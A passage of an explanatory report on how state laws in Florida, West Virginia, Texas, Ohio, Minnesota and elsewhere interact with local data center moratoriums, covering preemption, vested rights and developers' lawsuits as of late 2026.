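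Florida's water permits for large data centers depend on local zoning, so a permanent zoning ban would also block the water permit. A moratorium that only stops officials from processing applications might not, because the zoning could still allow data centers. Pennsylvania's August order requires state permits to wait for every local approval, so a local moratorium delays those permits too.

### West Virginia's override

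West Virginia's HB 2014 is much more explicit. In *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*, the legislature declared its intent "to occupy the whole field" of regulating certified data centers and microgrids, which are small power grids that can run separately from the main one. Its stated purpose was to make rules uniform across the state. The statute exempts certified projects from zoning and from local limits on noise, lighting and blocked views, and it expressly sets aside cities' home rule powers.

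The override covers only projects that the state certifies as "high impact", so an uncertified data center remains subject to any local zoning. Certified projects must still pay local property and business taxes and fees for services such as fire protection. Even so, local officials objected to how the law divides property tax revenue and to the loss of zoning power, according to MetroNews' *Local officials still question property tax split, zoning restrictions* (2025).

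In September 2026, after Google announced plans for a data center in the town of Buffalo, the Putnam County Commission passed a resolution stating that it expects developers to pay the full cost of their utilities, protect water supplies and limit light and noise (Johnson, 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*). If the state certifies Google's project, the county can't enforce its expectations on light and noise, although Google could agree to meet them. Jordan Charbonneau, a Putnam County resident whose land lies on a proposed gas pipeline route to another data center, called the resolution "a good sign" but had little faith that it would mean anything under state law.

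Governor Patrick Morrisey's data center plan also promises communities a say, but Johnson (2026) reports in *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process* that its key principles have no legal force.

### Bills to make every local government pause

A state can also bar local governments from approving data centers. The Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 1012* (2026) would have prohibited every county and city from issuing data center permits until March 1, 2027. Because Georgia's constitution gives zoning power to counties and cities, the bill relied on a separate clause that lets the legislature restrict land use to protect natural resources.

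State Representative Ruwa Romman, the bill's sponsor, told The Atlanta Voice that it was meant to give local and state officials time to write regulations. The Georgia Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The bill exempted permits issued before July 1, 2026, and its last recorded action was a second reading in the House on January 28, according to BillTrack50 (2026). A second Georgia bill, HB 1059, would also have barred local permits. The state's association of cities listed its position on HB 1059 as "evaluating".

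A North Carolina bill would stop both state and local approvals for data centers of 100 MW or more from August 2026 to August 2028, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 1189*. Michigan's proposal would ban both approving new data centers and starting to operate them until April 2027, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 Senate Bill 1018* (2026). Under the Michigan bill, a developer that already had every permit could finish its building but be unable to operate it until the ban ended.

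### Why Texas counties struggle to pause projects

Texas cities can zone land, but counties typically can't block development. This limit will matter more as more data centers are built outside city limits. About 12 percent of the state's existing data centers are outside city limits, compared with almost half of planned ones, according to *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit* (2026), a Texas Tribune story reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror.

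Hill County, in rural North Texas, adopted a moratorium of up to one year in May 2026. On May 27, the developer RCM Hill, which had contracts to buy more than 800 acres there, sued in federal court. The company argued that the county had exceeded its legal authority and that the delay could keep the company from meeting the state's requirements for requesting a grid connection.

On June 4, the commissioners voted unanimously to repeal the moratorium and adopt a checklist for developers. County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the commission, said the checklist drew on several state statutes and was more legally defensible than the moratorium. He still considered the moratorium a success because some less desirable projects had left the county and officials had gained time to learn about others.

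Two months later, Governor Greg Abbott paused grid connections across most of Texas through the state's utility commission and grid operator. Hill County had been unable to use land-use law to impose its own pause.

### How a court decides a conflict

A judge usually asks first whether the local government had the power, under home rule or a specific state law, to adopt a moratorium. If it did not, as RCM Hill argued in Texas, the developer can win without showing that the moratorium conflicts with a state data center law.

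If the local government has the power, the judge looks for a state law that takes it away. West Virginia's statute names the local rules it overrides, which is called express preemption. Without such a clause, a developer can argue that the state regulates the subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for local rules. The developer can also argue that the local rule conflicts with state law, either because nobody could obey both or because the local rule defeats the state law's purpose.

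An electricity tariff gives a developer weak grounds under these tests for challenging a local moratorium, because a company can pay state-approved rates and obey the county's zoning code at the same time.

Court decisions on fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas, show how courts might decide a closer case. In *Wallach v. Town of Dryden* (2014), New York's highest court upheld local zoning bans even though a state law overrode local regulation of the gas industry. The court distinguished between deciding where an industry may operate and regulating how it operates. Two years later, in *City of Fort Collins v. Colorado Oil and Gas Association*, Colorado's supreme court struck down a five-year fracking moratorium because it interfered with the state's own system for developing oil and gas.

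Most state data center laws are closer to the New York case, since they set terms for power and water and leave location to local officials. A long moratorium would be more vulnerable in a state that promotes data centers.

### Projects that started before the rules changed

States differ on when a developer gains a vested right to build under the old rules. Some grant it once the developer files a complete application, while others require a permit and substantial spending.

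Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted new data center zoning in October 2026, but the rules did not bind a project planned for a site of nearly 7 acres because its developers had already applied. The planning commission approved the plans 5 to 0 on November 12, after its chairman said members had to judge them under the old ordinance, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). The developers said they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible.

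Prologis had got much further with its project in Trenton, Ohio. The city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in the relevant industrial district, and that December it issued Prologis a zoning certificate for the 250 MW project. Prologis says it has since spent more than $42 million. In November 2026, about 80 percent of Trenton's voters approved a charter amendment banning data centers above 25 MW. Lawyers for residents then demanded that the city revoke the certificate, and three days later Prologis sued the city in federal court.

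Prologis argues that its permits and spending give it a vested right under Ohio law. The claim is strong on the facts it alleges, because the city kept issuing permits while a neighbor's appeal was pending. A win would protect this project but might not overturn the 25 MW limit for later ones. The city says it will defend the suit.

### Developers' lawsuits

Developers in several states have brought similar suits over moratoriums. Many say local officials violated their constitutional right to due process by expressly targeting their projects, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. In a due process claim, the plaintiff argues that the government took away a protected interest arbitrarily or without fair procedures. In other suits, developers claim a violation of equal protection, which limits the government's power to treat similar people or companies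 differently without a good reason.

Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty sued Gibraltar, Michigan, in August 2026 over a moratorium that stopped their application to build a 100 MW data center on a former steel mill site (Petrus, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*, 2026). That month, another company sued DeKalb County, Georgia, saying officials had promised that it could build a data center on its land (WSB-TV, *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium*, 2026). A second company soon made the same complaint about DeKalb. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's suit over a data center moratorium (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

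| Place | Developer's main claim | Latest reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | County exceeded its powers | County repealed the moratorium; unclear whether the suit will continue | The Gilmer Mirror |
| Gibraltar, Michigan | City unlawfully stopped an application | Suit filed, August 2026 | Petrus |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | County broke a promise; company seeks $30 million | Suit filed, August 2026 | WSB-TV |
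| Tennessee | Challenge to a moratorium | Judge dismissed the suit; developer may refile | Law360 |
| Trenton, Ohio | New limit can't apply to an approved project | Suit filed, November 2026 | Giella |

None of these suits has produced a reported ruling that a data center moratorium is unlawful. The Tennessee judge found that the developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming. Other developers could have similar trouble, because a company with an issued permit has a clearer property interest than one with a pending application or a contract to buy land. An official's promise, as in DeKalb County, is usually weaker evidence of a right to build than a permit.

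A lawsuit can lead a county to drop its moratorium even without a court ruling. For a rural county, even a small chance of owing $100 million may be a good reason to give up a moratorium that would have expired within a year anyway.

### Superior and Hermantown

On June 16, 2026, the city council of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers, although nobody had proposed one there. Google had proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, across the state border near Duluth, and Data Center Watch presents Superior's decision as a result of that plan. The connection is plausible, but Councilor Garner Moffat, who proposed the moratorium, gave a broader reason. According to Strandberg (2026), in *Superior Council Passes Data Center Moratorium*, he said data centers had become so controversial nationally that the city should review the idea before any company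 applied.

| | Superior, Wisconsin | Hermantown, Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Local land-use decision | One-year moratorium, to June 2027 | Zoning change, special use permit and development agreement |
| State electricity rules for data centers | No 2025 or 2026 law identified | HF 16 requires separate terms for "very large" customers |
| State water rules for data centers | No 2025 or 2026 law identified | HF 16 adds permit conditions for projects above its power and water thresholds |

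If Superior's moratorium expires before the city adopts new zoning, a developer there would face fewer rules specific to data centers than Google does in Minnesota. Wisconsin's ordinary utility and environmental rules would still apply.

HF 16 left Hermantown free to approve or refuse the project. On October 30, the city council unanimously approved the development agreement and a special use permit, after protests twice delayed the vote. The project would have 1.7 million square feet of space on more than 200 acres, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026).

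Before the vote, Google had dropped a request for up to $80 million in property tax breaks, cut the number of buildings from four to three and agreed to monitor nearby private wells. It also capped the buildings' height at 33 feet. A $210 million decommissioning agreement is meant to protect the city if Google abandons the site or never finishes it. HF 16 doesn't cover building height or the cost of clearing an abandoned site, so the city's power over land use still mattered even though the city never adopted a moratorium.

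Many residents were not satisfied with the changes, which opponents said were too small. Three pending lawsuits challenge the environmental review, the zoning process and the ownership of the land. Superior's moratorium has no effect on the Hermantown data center or the lawsuits. If the data center strains the region's power supply, people in Superior will have to rely on Minnesota's rules and on utility regulators.

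### Do state rules reduce moratoriums or prompt them?

Florida offers the best evidence that a state law can prompt local moratoriums. DeSantis signed SB 484 on May 7, 2026, and its clause on local governments' authority took effect immediately. Citrus County adopted a moratorium on May 26, the first in Florida that WWALS (2026), a group that protects the Suwannee River, had heard of. On June 23, Clay, Hernando and Lake counties advanced 12-month moratoriums, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *3 Florida Counties Ban A.I. Data Centers In One Day* (2026). Wakulla and Jackson counties had passed permanent bans earlier that month. Pasco County adopted a one-year moratorium in July, and by September Orange County was planning one.

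Moratoriums were also spreading in other states, so the timing alone doesn't prove that SB 484 caused Florida's. But in Santa Rosa County, Commissioner Kerry Smith cited the law when he proposed a 12-month moratorium, saying it followed from what "the state is giving us the ability to do". He warned that a total ban would be "easily defeated" in court, according to *Santa Rosa to develop a 12-month moratorium on data centers* (Averhart, 2026). The commissioners voted 3 to 1 to have staff draft the moratorium. SB 484 seems to have made officials there confident enough to pause projects but not to ban them.

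West Virginia's law probably leads to fewer moratoriums, because local governments can't enforce them against certified projects. Local opposition continues, now through resolutions like Putnam County's.

The available data allow only a rough comparison between states with and without enacted rules, based on the November ballot measures. At least 34 of the 41 measures were in states outside the 20 with confirmed laws: 21 in Ohio, seven in Illinois, four in Maine and one each in Wisconsin and North Dakota. This is weak evidence that voters act where legislatures haven't, because Ohio may have a qualifying law. If it does, the 34 falls to 13. States also differ in how easily residents can put a local measure on the ballot.

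Other examples are mixed. Colorado's legislature rejected a data center bill in 2026, and Denver, Longmont and Woodland Park adopted moratoriums, according to McGuireWoods. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban in June, three months before the state enacted its seven new laws. A fair test would need the number of moratoriums and proposed projects in each state, and the powers of its local governments. Public concern could also cause both state laws and local moratoriums, so finding them in the same state wouldn't show that one led to the other.

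News coverage through early December includes no clear example of a local government lifting a moratorium because its state had adopted rules. Hill County replaced its moratorium with its own rules, and only after a lawsuit. This is probably because many towns adopt moratoriums to give themselves time to rewrite their zoning codes, and a new electricity tariff doesn't set how far a data center should be from houses or how much noise it may make.

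### The argument over a patchwork of rules

Companies that build in several states have reason to want uniform rules, especially because a new moratorium can stop a project after they have chosen a site. West Virginia's legislature accepted the argument for uniform rules when it overrode local ones.

McGuireWoods, which advises developers, emphasizes unpredictability more than variety. It warns that local approvals now determine whether projects go ahead and that companies with projects under way "cannot rely on prior assurances". The firm sells help with protecting existing approvals, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but Trenton's reversal within a year shows that the concern is real.

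Local officials reply that the right rules depend on the place. Rhett Rowell, a Santa Rosa County commissioner, said the question was whether a data center was compatible with the area. Another commissioner doubted that the local power grid could support one. In Pinellas County, Peters argued that data centers create few jobs, which weakens the case for giving up local control to attract them.

Overriding local zoning would remove only some of the variation in rules, because state rules would still differ, for example in the size of data center they cover. The complaint about sudden changes is stronger. A state could address it without taking away local power by setting a clear date after which new local rules no longer apply to a project. If filing an application were enough to protect a project from new rules, developers might rush to file for sites they never intended to use. The state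 could discourage that by requiring applicants to control the land and start construction by a deadline.
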